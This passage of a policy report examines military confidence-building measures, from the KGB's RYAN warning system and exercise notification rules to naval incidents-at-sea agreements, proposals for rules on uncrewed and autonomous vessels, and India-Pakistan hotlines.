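The Board describes a computer model that used some 40,000 weighted military, political and economic elements to score Soviet power against that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. KGB specialists thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60 but would have liked 70. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. Below 40, the KGB would tell the leadership that it could not guarantee the country's security. The Board did not know how far the Politburo relied on the model and found no war plans tied to it.

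Miles doubts that RYAN could have driven any decision in 1983. That October, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about the project still lay ahead. The KGB settled its final list of 292 warning signs only in 1986. The two accounts may partly describe different things, since the KGB could have had a working model of the balance of power while its system for detecting an attack was unfinished. In that case the score measured Soviet weakness, and the KGB's analysts assumed that weakness would tempt the United States to attack.

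*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, quotes Gordievsky on a different fault, a "vicious circle" in the reporting from abroad. Moscow required officers to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, became alarmed by their reports and asked for more. Most officers in London doubted the whole effort but wanted to look diligent. According to the Board, one of them reported a local campaign for blood donors because Moscow had asked for evidence of blood drives. Moscow singled out the report for praise. In March 1984 the London office sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Reports to Moscow usually did not name their specific source, so a newspaper story could look like information from an agent.

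Some signs on a long list will always appear, even in peacetime. Suppose each of the 292 signs has a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month for an innocent reason. About 15 will then appear each month. If a large exercise raises the chance to 15%, about 44 will appear, and if real preparations for war raise it to 60%, about 175 will. An analyst who knows these figures will not be troubled by 15 signs, or even 44, but one who has no record of how often each sign appears in quiet times may take the usual 15 as evidence of an attack.

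The requirement to report makes this worse. If officers would send the same reports whether or not war was coming, even a large number of reports provides no information about whether it is, just as a reassurance is uninformative if every kind of state would send it.

Exercises themselves also counted as warning signs. The catalogue that Schaefer and colleagues published lists the preparation of large exercises, because they raise the readiness of American forces. NATO's autumn exercises would have matched other entries too, including large airlifts of troops, the issue of protective clothing and changes in communications. In February 1983 the KGB had told its offices abroad that an attack might come disguised as manoeuvres. Soviet planners had reason to think of this, since their own army had used exercises to cover its move into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

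Some of the people running RYAN saw the problem. In 1984 a KGB deputy director worried that false signs might deceive them, and Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, asked for constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis. By early 1985 the KGB no longer took the threat seriously. When a senior officer from London raised the subject in Moscow, a colleague replied with what the Board calls "a strong Russian expletive". The monthly reports continued until at least April 1989.

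An AI system could read every newspaper in London in minutes and find far more blood drives than the KGB did. It would be useful only if its users also had it count how often each sign appears when nothing is wrong, and look as hard for evidence that the rival is not preparing to attack as for evidence that it is.

### Notices, observers and inspectors

European states had begun to address the problem before Able Archer. Thirty-five states, from both blocs and outside them, agreed in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to announce large manoeuvres to each other. The arrangement was voluntary, and hosts could choose whether to invite observers. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced its Zapad-81 exercise without giving the number of troops, and the United States accused it of breaking its commitment.

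The 1986 Stockholm Document made the notices a firm political obligation, though still not a legal one, and let states check them. The 1990 Vienna Document and its later versions lowered the thresholds and added a yearly exchange of information about forces. The table lists the main rules for land forces.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| States must announce exercises of | more than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
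| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| States must invite observers at | no fixed level | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a state must accept | none | up to three a year | up to three a year |

The inspections mattered most. A state that doubts a notice can ask to inspect the exercise, and the host cannot refuse. The host must reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors in within 36 hours of the request. American officers made the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Stockholm Document also barred exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless the host had listed them by the previous November, so a government that wanted to use one to hide an attack would have to start lying long in advance.

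These rules would have done little about Able Archer. They apply according to the number of troops and tanks in the field, and a command-post exercise needs few of either. Warsaw Pact intelligence services also already knew roughly when the 1983 exercise would happen and what it would contain. They were unsure whether it might hide something else, and a visit to a headquarters might have settled that better than another announcement.

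The same gap exists for AI, because observers cannot see a rival's software. At an exercise, they could count the drones but not tell which ones needed a pilot. They might find out if the host jammed its own radio links and some drones kept operating, but armed forces would be reluctant to show a rival which drones could do that.

### Small exercises on paper, and the invasion of Ukraine

A state can avoid observers by splitting a large exercise into smaller ones. The Vienna Document applies its thresholds to activities under a single operational command, so a government can hold several exercises at the same time and declare each one separately. For Zapad 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the threshold for inviting observers. Some Western governments thought the real number was several times larger.

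Snap exercises, which commanders order without warning their own troops, are also an exception. The host has to announce them only when they begin. In February 2014 Russia called a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops while its soldiers were seizing Crimea.

The hardest test came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Under the Vienna Document, a state worried by another's unusual military activity can demand an explanation, which the other must give within 48 hours, and can then call a meeting. Ukraine called one during a Russian build-up in April 2021, and Russia stayed away. In February 2022, with as many as 190,000 Russian personnel in and around Ukraine by American estimates, Ukraine again formally requested an explanation. Russia neither answered nor attended the meeting that followed. Russia and Belarus said the Russian troops in Belarus were taking part in an exercise that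 would end on 20 February. They extended the exercise that day, and on 24 February Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus.

Russia's silence was informative. Suppose an observer put the chance of an invasion at 50% and believed that 90% of governments with innocent plans would answer such a request, but only 30% of those planning an attack. Silence would raise the observer's estimate to about 88%. Refusing to answer such a request is more revealing than refusing a telephone call, because the government has agreed to the procedure in advance and would lose little by answering honestly.

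Satellites had already photographed the build-up, but the procedure removed an innocent explanation for it, since a government that was only training its troops could have invited inspectors to watch. That gave Ukraine and its supporters a little more reason to prepare, although some European governments still doubted that Russia would attack. The Vienna Document was meant to help states that fear being misread prove that they are not going to attack, so it gave Russia's government, which intended to invade, no reason to stop.

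Rules on exercises can help expose a planned attack, but they cannot prevent one. They can prevent a war that begins by mistake if the state holding the exercise wants its rival to believe it is only training and the rival sends observers.

### Practising an AI incident together

Rivals can also practise together. In a tabletop exercise, players sit in a room, hear how an imaginary crisis unfolds and decide what to do at each stage. Rivals would hold a joint exercise mainly to learn about each other, whereas researchers run wargames to study how people behave.

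A 2023 CNAS workshop gives an idea of what an exercise on AI might look like. In its scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, the United States had sent forces to support the Philippines, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous craft in the area. The organisers gave each group of players different confidence-building measures, which the scenario assumed had been agreed before the crisis. Comparing the groups could show whether a measure made any difference. Founders Pledge, which helped fund the project, reports in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* that the exercise exposed weaknesses in the proposals but does not say which measures worked best.

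The players included current and former American officials, military officers and AI experts. The account mentions no Chinese participants, although some players had recently met Chinese experts in unofficial talks. The exercise could therefore show what Americans expected China to do, but not whether those expectations were correct.

In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shoker, Reddie and colleagues propose tabletop exercises and joint red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its flaws. The proposals came from a workshop that OpenAI held with a research group at Berkeley. They note that AI companies often publish their safety tests but keep their methods for improving performance secret, and suggest that rivals could cooperate on safety in the same way. This is easier for a company than for an army, whose enemies could exploit any flaw that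 a safety test revealed.

A joint exercise could avoid this by using an invented machine. Suppose American and Chinese teams are told that one side's underwater drone has rammed the other's survey ship and stopped responding to its operators. Each team writes down what it believes has happened, and what it would say and do in the next hour. When the teams compare answers, they might find that the drone's owner would spend the hour looking for the fault without saying anything, and that the other team would take this silence as an admission.

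In a joint exercise, each side would learn which facts the other asks for first, who has to approve an answer and how long that takes, and which words sound like a threat in translation. It might also discover that a step it considers routine, such as sending a second drone to recover the first, looks to the other like another attack. Unofficial meetings had given the Pentagon similar knowledge before Mark Milley's call to Beijing in 2020.

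Neither team would reveal the point at which its government would open fire, how its systems fail or how well it can track the other's drones. Because players know the rival is studying them, they may act more calmly than they would in a crisis, to look responsible, or more aggressively, to deter. Their moves in the game are therefore weak evidence of their government's intentions, but how long they take to agree on a message is harder to fake.

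Unofficial experts can speak more freely than officials, but they cannot commit their governments and will not be on duty when a real drone goes astray. It would make sense for experts to work out the scenarios first and for serving officers, including the junior ones who would have to answer the first call, to play them afterwards.

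## Rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and for uncrewed vehicles

An army can announce an exercise weeks ahead, but rival ships and aircraft meet every day without notice, often because one is spying on the other. A captain may have only a minute or two to judge whether an approaching destroyer will turn. Since 1972, some navies have had agreements on how their crews should behave in these encounters.

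### Games of chicken

During the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into an oceangoing fleet, and its ships began to follow American ships around the world. Crews on both sides steered at each other to see who would turn first. They also "shouldered" rival ships (bumped them on purpose), flew low over their decks, aimed weapons as if to attack and shone searchlights into the bridge. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the bomber, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012).

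Even minor collisions could have political effects. American and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days in 1967, with little damage. Griffiths (2010) recounts in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* that Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted future guidance to American captains to include the possible use of weapons. The head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, replied that it was easy to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

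Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, attribute the agreement mainly to fear that an incident would escalate. They also cite improving relations and the fact that each side now spied on the other in similar ways, so both had ships and aircraft to protect. A Soviet interpreter said privately that Soviet naval leaders doubted the maturity and ship-handling of some of their young captains and wanted rules partly to restrain them.

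### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Gorshkov and the US Navy secretary, John Warner, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Naval staffs had negotiated it in two nine-day sessions, and Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the speed to their practical approach and lack of publicity. The main rules are:

- Ships must keep well clear of each other, must not disrupt the other side's formations, and must give room to ships that are launching or landing aircraft.
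- A ship that is watching another must not embarrass or endanger it.
- Crews must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges.
- Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution and must not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything it plans to do that could endanger ships or aircraft.

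A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. During the first year, the two navies also worked out a set of signals so that captains could tell each other what they were doing. One signal meant that a ship was towing survey equipment and could not easily turn.

The agreement sets no minimum distance. Soviet negotiators asked for one, but the Americans refused. Pedrozo thinks they were right to refuse, because a fixed distance could be used to push surveillance ships away. The meaning of "well clear" therefore depends on the judgment of a competent captain.

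When a crew broke the rules, its rivals could complain through the naval attaché, the officer who represents a navy at an embassy, without having to go through diplomats. Once a year, delegations led by admirals reviewed the incidents. David Winkler, a historian of the agreement, writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Americans stamped their papers for these meetings "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". At one meeting, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had violated the agreement and said the pilot would be punished. U.S. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that Soviet crews had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review. The Americans, in turn, had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

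The reviews continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet crews of eight violations around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that Moscow might then claim the agreement had been broken, and that the review was the proper place to complain. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the American delegation went to Moscow as planned but declined the usual lavish outings. In 1985 Washington delayed the review by six months after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany. The two navies were still holding reviews in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

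### Did incidents fall?

The usual figure is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo gives it, citing an article by a retired American admiral, but does not say who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. The total could also have fallen because the fleets met less often.

The choice of starting year matters too, because a comparison that starts in a bad year will show an improvement whether or not the rules worked. Redden and Saunders note that incidents dropped markedly in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, before there was any agreement, then rose again in 1970. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but he was navy secretary and was praising his own service's agreement.

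A better test came in October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo records no serious incidents between them. Good relations can hardly explain this, because the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces that same month.

### The Black Sea collision of 1988

On 12 February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* off Crimea. The American ships had entered the Soviet territorial sea, the belt of coastal water that a state controls. The United States claimed a right of innocent passage, which allows a foreign ship to cross such waters if it does nothing to threaten the coastal state. Moscow said that warships needed permission. The 1972 agreement covered the high seas and had no rule on who was entitled to be in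 Soviet waters.

Griffiths thinks the agreement still helped. Both governments had ordered their ships to act as they did, and the captains could talk to each other by radio, so each understood what the other was doing. Four months after the collision, admirals discussed it at their yearly review and made recommendations to their governments. In September 1989 Moscow accepted that warships could make innocent passage without notice or permission.

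Pedrozo puts more weight on both countries' large fleets and their desire to sail wherever they liked. The Soviet Union might well have changed its position without the review. But the review let the admirals discuss a deliberate collision without accusing each other in public.

### The arrangements with China

The United States and China have similar rules, but they developed them in stages over 17 years. In 1998 their defence ministries agreed to hold yearly consultations on safety at sea, but the agreement contained no detailed rules or signals. American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it sounded like the Cold War.

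On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter intercepted an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off the island of Hainan and collided with it. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. Each government blamed the other's pilot, though Griffiths thinks the collision was an accident. During the crisis, the American ambassador waited 12 hours for a reply from the Chinese foreign ministry. The consultations set up under the 1998 agreement did nothing to prevent the collision or settle the crisis, and officials did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September.

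In 2000 a working group of Pacific navies introduced a voluntary code, including signals, for unplanned encounters at sea, and 21 navies reaffirmed it at Qingdao in April 2014. That summer a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol aircraft. Eight weeks of negotiations followed, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, on Andrew Erickson's website. In November the Chinese and American defence ministers signed rules of behaviour for encounters, and they added rules for aircraft ten months later.

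| | US-Soviet agreement, 1972 | US-China consultations, 1998 | Pacific navies' code, 2000 and 2014 | US-China rules, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on simulated attacks | yes | no | advice only | yes |
| Signals between ships | yes, from the first year | no | yes | uses the Pacific code |
| Regular review | yes, between navies | yes, between ministries | no | uses the 1998 consultations |
| Signed on behalf of | governments | defence ministries | navies, voluntarily | defence ministries |

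By 2015, American and Chinese crews had roughly the same instructions on paper as American and Soviet crews had in 1973.

### Counts of risky encounters

China's behaviour seemed to improve for a time. Townshend and Medcalf wrote in *Shifting waters* that China had toned down its aggression at sea and begun to accept confidence-building measures, which lowered the risk of an unintended clash. China turned instead to less confrontational ways of asserting its claims.

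The incidents continued, however. The US Pacific Fleet recorded 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with Chinese forces between 2016 and late 2018, and only one with Russian forces, according to WRAL's *US Navy has had 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with China*. In October 2023 the US defence department said it had counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

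These totals are not comparable, because the first covers one fleet and the second covers only aircraft. Independent counts are much lower. Strating, in *Assessing Military and Non-Military Incidents at Sea in the Asia-Pacific*, found 59 incidents involving non-military vessels between 2010 and 2022, about three times the number between armed forces. That implies roughly 20 military incidents over the same period, most of them between the United States and China. Researchers who rely on published reports will miss most intercepts, while the Pentagon decides which ones are risky and has a reason to publicise them. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, published the view that most encounters are safe and professional, and that American operations close to China strain the rules.

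A small risk per intercept adds up. If one risky intercept in a thousand ended in a collision, the chance of at least one collision in 180 such intercepts would be 16%.

### Why similar rules gave different results

Redden and Saunders argue that the rules are good enough and that China sometimes chooses to break them. Most of the incidents occur in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls fishing and minerals. The United States holds that any navy may gather intelligence there. China regards this as a hostile act, so it makes these missions dangerous in the hope that Washington will stop them. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but cared more about national security. Thomas Schelling called pressure that works by raising the risk of an accident a "threat that leaves something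 to chance".

If so, a safety rule would require China to give up the pressure and get nothing in return. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, describes the deadlock in the South China Morning Post's *US and China should learn from the Cold War*. The Americans wanted to discuss how to make close encounters safer, and the Chinese replied that the encounters should stop. Washington and Moscow did not have this dispute over the high seas, where each wanted to watch the other's fleet.

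Winkler accepts that this disagreement matters but adds two other problems. The Soviet and American navies handled violations quietly, whereas the Pentagon now releases videos of Chinese pilots, and a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit to bad flying once the video is public. The agreements with China also bind only the defence ministries, and Chinese leaders have repeatedly ordered their ministry to break off contact, usually over Taiwan. He would like the two presidents to sign a new accord at a summit.

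China also uses ships that the rules do not cover. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. Two were cargo ships, to which an agreement between navies would not have applied. Their crews tried to snag the American ship's underwater cable, then stopped in front of the ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop.

The political explanation fits the recent record best. Chinese pilots evidently knew how to fly safely and did so when their commanders wanted them to. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023 and agreed to reopen military talks, American officials reported far fewer risky intercepts, although the rules had not changed.

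Redden and Saunders thought in 2012 that China might become more willing to accept restraint over the next 10 to 15 years, as its navy grew and spent more time far from home. Most of that period has passed, and China now has a large oceangoing fleet with aircraft carriers. But the surge of risky intercepts came after 2021, when much of that fleet was already at sea.

### Vehicles with nobody on board

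On 15 December 2016, the *Bowditch*, an American survey ship, was about to recover an underwater drone about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines when sailors from a Chinese navy ship launched a small boat and took the drone. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese crew ignored them. China's defence ministry later said the sailors had found an unidentified device and examined it to protect passing ships. China returned the drone five days after taking it.

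Nobody could have given that explanation for seizing the *Bowditch* itself. When a Chinese frigate ordered the same ship out of the Yellow Sea in 2001, the American crew could answer, refuse or call for help. The drone had no crew to do so, and taking it put no American sailor at risk. The 2014 rules may not have applied, since Founders Pledge reports that the rules' definition of a military vessel seems to leave out uncrewed craft.

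On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the Pentagon, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone. The 1972 agreement, which requires pilots to approach the other side's aircraft with caution, was still in force. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) says it is doubtful that any such measure would have prevented the collision, because a state can break an agreement if it wants to.

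Pilots also take risks around crewed aircraft. In April 2016 a Russian pilot rolled his fighter over an American reconnaissance aircraft, one of the episodes that *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) called rare hiccups. But a pilot who dumps fuel on a drone need not worry about killing anyone, and the victim's government has less reason to retaliate. China held an American crew for eleven days in 2001, while in 2023 the United States lost only a drone. CNAS suggests that governments may find uncrewed vehicles useful in a crisis for this reason, as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation.

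In the 2016 and 2023 incidents, people acted against uncrewed vehicles, and everyone knew that people had made the decisions. If a drone rammed a ship, it would be harder to tell whether anyone had ordered it to. If the drone had lost contact with its base, its owner might be unable to call it back even after realising what had happened. A rival might also provoke a drone to find out how it reacts, which CNAS calls collecting "stimulative intelligence".

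Software could also make encounters safer. CNAS notes that human error is the most common cause of collisions at sea, and that autonomous navigation may reduce it. Anger and the desire to impress shipmates would not affect how a program steers. Navies may still have reason to worry about how it will behave. Soviet admirals had a similar worry about their young captains, which helped to produce the rules of 1972.

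### Proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement

In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Its rules would cover how vehicles behave, because outsiders can observe that but cannot inspect the code. States would share information about deployments in disputed areas and have a channel for asking about a vehicle's actions. They could also declare some areas off limits and mark vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are.

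Horowitz and Scharre favor rules that states would harm their own interests by breaking. One of their examples is the ban on killing enemies who surrender, because an army that breaks it gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. If states could not agree on common rules, each could still announce how its own vehicles would behave. For example, a state might declare a "shoot-second" posture, in which its armed autonomous vehicles never fire first but fire back if attacked. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that such rules can collapse. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow certain procedures before attacking merchant ships. A submarine that surfaced to do so could easily be sunk, so submarine crews soon stopped following the law.

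The 2024 CNAS paper, by former submarine officer Thomas Shugart, is more specific about the United States and China. It recommends extending their existing rules to uncrewed vehicles, starting with a declaration by Washington and its allies. The two countries would provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships could reach a drone or its operators, avoid blinding a drone's navigation sensors or jamming its controls, and have a way to signal that a vehicle was out of control. They would also promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles and consider keeping armed drones out of certain areas. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear promise at any time.

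Shugart prefers rules that a rival can check:

| Usually possible to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and course | Whether software or a remote pilot is in control |
| Lights, markings and radio broadcasts | When the vehicle is programmed to open fire |
| Some kinds of visible weapon | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |
| Everyday behaviour around other ships | Who owns it, and how many others are nearby |

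By this standard, markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is would be weak. A rival can see a light but cannot tell whether it shows the vehicle's true mode, and a navy might gain by presenting an autonomous boat as a piloted one. Many vehicles also switch between modes. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal. The promise about nuclear weapons also fails to meet this standard, although Shugart includes it.

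Areas closed to drones would be easier to police, at least for large surface craft, but harder to agree on. Both sides claim the riskiest waters, and a government may fear that keeping its drones out would weaken its claim.

Ships that cannot manoeuvre already show two red lights at night or two black balls by day. A drone could show the same signal when it lost contact with its operators. An attacker could show it too, so other crews would have little reason to believe it unless showing it put the drone at a disadvantage. States might agree, for example, that a drone showing the signal must stop its engines and that anyone may tow it clear of shipping. An attacker using the signal would then have to stop the drone and risk losing it.

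### Two boats that will not leave each other alone

Imagine that states A and B each send an armed autonomous patrol boat into disputed waters. A's boat has instructions to follow any foreign boat at 300 metres. B's boat has instructions to keep at least 500 metres from any foreign boat. They meet 42 nautical miles off A's coast, with A's boat on the seaward side.

A's boat closes to 300 metres, so B's boat moves away towards A's coast, and A's boat follows. At 10 knots, B's boat covers 30 nautical miles in three hours and reaches the edge of A's territorial sea, 12 nautical miles from land. Officers in A see an armed foreign boat heading for their coast, while officers in B see their boat being chased. Both programs have worked as designed, and neither includes an instruction to attack or to enter anyone's waters.

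The 1972 wording would not solve this, because each boat is "well clear" by its own programmers' definition. Two captains would probably notice within minutes that the chase was pointless, but software needs an agreed number. If both states required a following boat to stay at least 600 metres away, A's boat would stop there and B's would stay where it was. The margin has to allow for errors. If A's sensors overestimated the distance by 150 metres, its boat would stop 450 metres away and the chase would start again.

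An agreed distance would be easy to check by radar, but it would raise the same objection the United States made in 1972. China could ask for 600 metres one year and 20 miles the next, and use the rule to keep American drones away from its coast. Applying the distance only between two uncrewed vehicles would limit this danger, because crewed surveillance ships could still come closer.

Suppose both boats follow the shoot-second rule. It works as long as each can tell whether the other has fired, but waves, fireworks from a fishing boat or a sensor fault might look like gunfire. Suppose each boat makes this mistake once in 10,000 hours near a rival. If 50 pairs of boats follow each other around the clock, the 100 boats spend a total of 2,400 hours a day near a rival, so one of them wrongly fires "back" about every four days. Its rival is then under attack and returns fire, as the rule allows.

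The two states could reduce the danger by requiring a boat to detect two signs of an attack before firing back, such as the sound of a shot and damage to the hull, though a hard collision might produce both. They could also require a person to approve any return fire, and have the boat withdraw if it cannot reach one. A crewed ship may have to shoot quickly to save lives, but a state can risk losing an uncrewed boat while it finds out what happened. However, a rival that knew the boats would not fire back might sink more of them, and Horowitz and Scharre proposed the threat of return fire to discourage that.

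### What governments have adopted

No government has publicly signed an autonomous incidents agreement of the kind Horowitz and Scharre proposed. The United States and China have not announced an extension of their 2014 rules to uncrewed boats. The incident channel the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 could cover one part of the proposal, a way to ask about a vehicle's behaviour.

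Civilian regulators have gone further. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, planned optional guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and binding rules for 2028, but has since delayed the binding rules to 2032. They are meant for cargo ships rather than warships. But the 2014 rules and the Pacific navies' code both rely on the ordinary regulations for preventing collisions, so a civilian rule on how an uncrewed ship should signal or give way could provide the two navies with a starting point that neither had to propose.

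## Did the agreements reduce crises, or did better relations?

Naval incidents between the United States and the Soviet Union fell after the two countries signed rules in 1972, but they had also fallen in 1968, when there were no rules, so the agreement may not have caused the later drop. It is also hard to tell whether hotlines, launch notices and exercise rules reduce crises. Governments usually agree to them after a scare or while relations are improving, and either could explain the calm that follows.

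### Why calm after an agreement proves little

If rivals sign agreements only just after a crisis, crises will seem to become less frequent afterwards even if the agreements have no effect. Suppose two rivals have a 10% chance of a serious crisis every year, whatever they sign. The year before each signing would always contain a crisis, while the year after would contain one only 10% of the time, which would look like a 90% fall. The first hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes leaders on both sides who came out of that crisis chastened and wanted to handle the next one better. They might have been more careful even without a hotline.

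Comparing rivals that sign agreements with rivals that don't can mislead in either direction. Suppose 100 pairs of states get on fairly well and each have a 10% chance of a crisis in the next decade, while 100 hostile pairs each have a 50% chance. Half of the 200 pairs sign an agreement.

| | Crises among the 100 pairs that sign | Crises among the 100 that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement does nothing, and 80 of the signers are friendlier pairs | 18 | 42 |
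| The agreement cuts the risk by a fifth, and 80 of the signers are hostile pairs | 34 | 18 |

The useless agreement in the first row seems to have more than halved the number of crises, while the useful one in the second row seems to have nearly doubled it.

The historical record also covers wars that happened better than wars that were avoided. An avoided war leaves at most a log of calls, which may stay secret for decades, and nobody can say when it would have begun. It helps to examine particular crises and ask whether anyone used the measure, whether the other side believed the message, and whether anyone then acted differently.

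### India and Pakistan

Few rivals have signed as much as India and Pakistan, or had as many crises afterwards.

| Year | Measure | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| After 1971 | Hotline between the armies' operations chiefs | After a war |
| 1988 | Promise not to attack nuclear sites, with lists exchanged every January | New government in Pakistan, two years after a scare |
| 1989 | Hotline between prime ministers | The same thaw |
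| 1991 | Notice of large exercises, and limits on military flights near the border | After a crisis in 1990 |
| 2005 | Notice of ballistic missile tests | During peace talks |
| 2007 | Notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons | During peace talks |

The scare before 1988 came from Brasstacks, an exercise India held in the Rajasthan desert in the winter of 1986–87 with perhaps 250,000 troops or more. Pakistan kept its own forces in the field and moved some towards Indian Punjab, and in January India rushed units to Punjab. The operations chiefs already had their hotline, but India's explanations did not settle Pakistan's doubts, and no agreement obliged India to say more. Diplomats meeting in Delhi ended the standoff by arranging for both armies to pull back.

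P. N. Hoon, who commanded Indian forces in the west during Brasstacks, later claimed that the exercise was really a plan for war. If he was right, the crisis was not the textbook spiral of misunderstanding it appears to be, and a notice describing Brasstacks as an exercise would have been a lie.

No major crisis between India and Pakistan has begun with a misread exercise since they agreed in 1991 to announce exercises, but this is weak evidence that the agreement helped. If Brasstacks was the only crisis of its kind in the 40 years after independence, then at that rate the chance of seeing none in the next 35 years would be about 42% even without an agreement.

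In February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan met in Lahore and promised further confidence-building measures. Pakistani soldiers were meanwhile preparing to occupy, or already occupying, mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May, and the two armies fought until July. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK India* (2024), Prime Minister Vajpayee used the leaders' hotline more than once early in the fighting to tell his counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, what India thought and was doing. There was no misunderstanding for a call to clear up. Sharif has also said that his generals kept the operation from him, which they deny. If his account is true, Vajpayee was calling someone who did not control the operation.

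In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India bombed a target inside Pakistan, and Pakistan bombed in return and captured an Indian pilot. French (2019), in *Can confidence building measures break the impasse between India and Pakistan*, notes that the two countries had an impressive array of confidence-building measures in place. They did not use the leaders' hotline, although the Pakistani prime minister, Imran Khan, wanted to talk. Khan announced in parliament that Pakistan would free the pilot. This did more to calm the crisis than a private assurance could have, because it meant giving up a prisoner. During the same fighting, Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing everyone on board and a civilian on the ground. If the helicopter had been Pakistani, a call would not easily have persuaded Islamabad that shooting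 it down was a mistake.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without hurting anyone. This is the closest of these episodes to an AI incident, because a weapon did something no authority had ordered and the other side had to guess why. India did not call Pakistan. The Pakistani army announced the intrusion the next day, and India admitted the accident the day after that. The 2005 agreement covers tests of ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles, and the 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, whereas this missile had no warhead. But an Indian officer could still have used the armies' hotline within minutes. Pakistan did not retaliate, probably because the missile came alone on a quiet day. During the crisis of February 2019, India might not have had two days to explain itself.

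After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025. India's operations chief said afterwards that he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who told him a severe response was inevitable. Four days of strikes with missiles, drones and aircraft followed. On the afternoon of 10 May the Pakistani officer telephoned him, and within about an hour and a half the two armies had a ceasefire. President Trump said Washington had brokered it, which India denied. Either way, the hotline between the operations chiefs did not prevent a retaliation that Pakistan had decided on, but it let the armies stop quickly once both wanted to.

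The crises of 1999, 2019 and 2025 each began with a planned infiltration or a militant attack. Neither is a misunderstanding, so the number of crises is little evidence of whether the measures prevent misunderstandings. The strategist Bharat Karnad argued that East-West measures did not suit India and Pakistan at all, because they aim to prevent total war between states with little in common, while India and Pakistan share a culture and have deliberately kept their wars limited. Kargil, where India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line, fits his view fairly well. The strikes of 2025 reached much further into both countries, and their restraint now looks less dependable.

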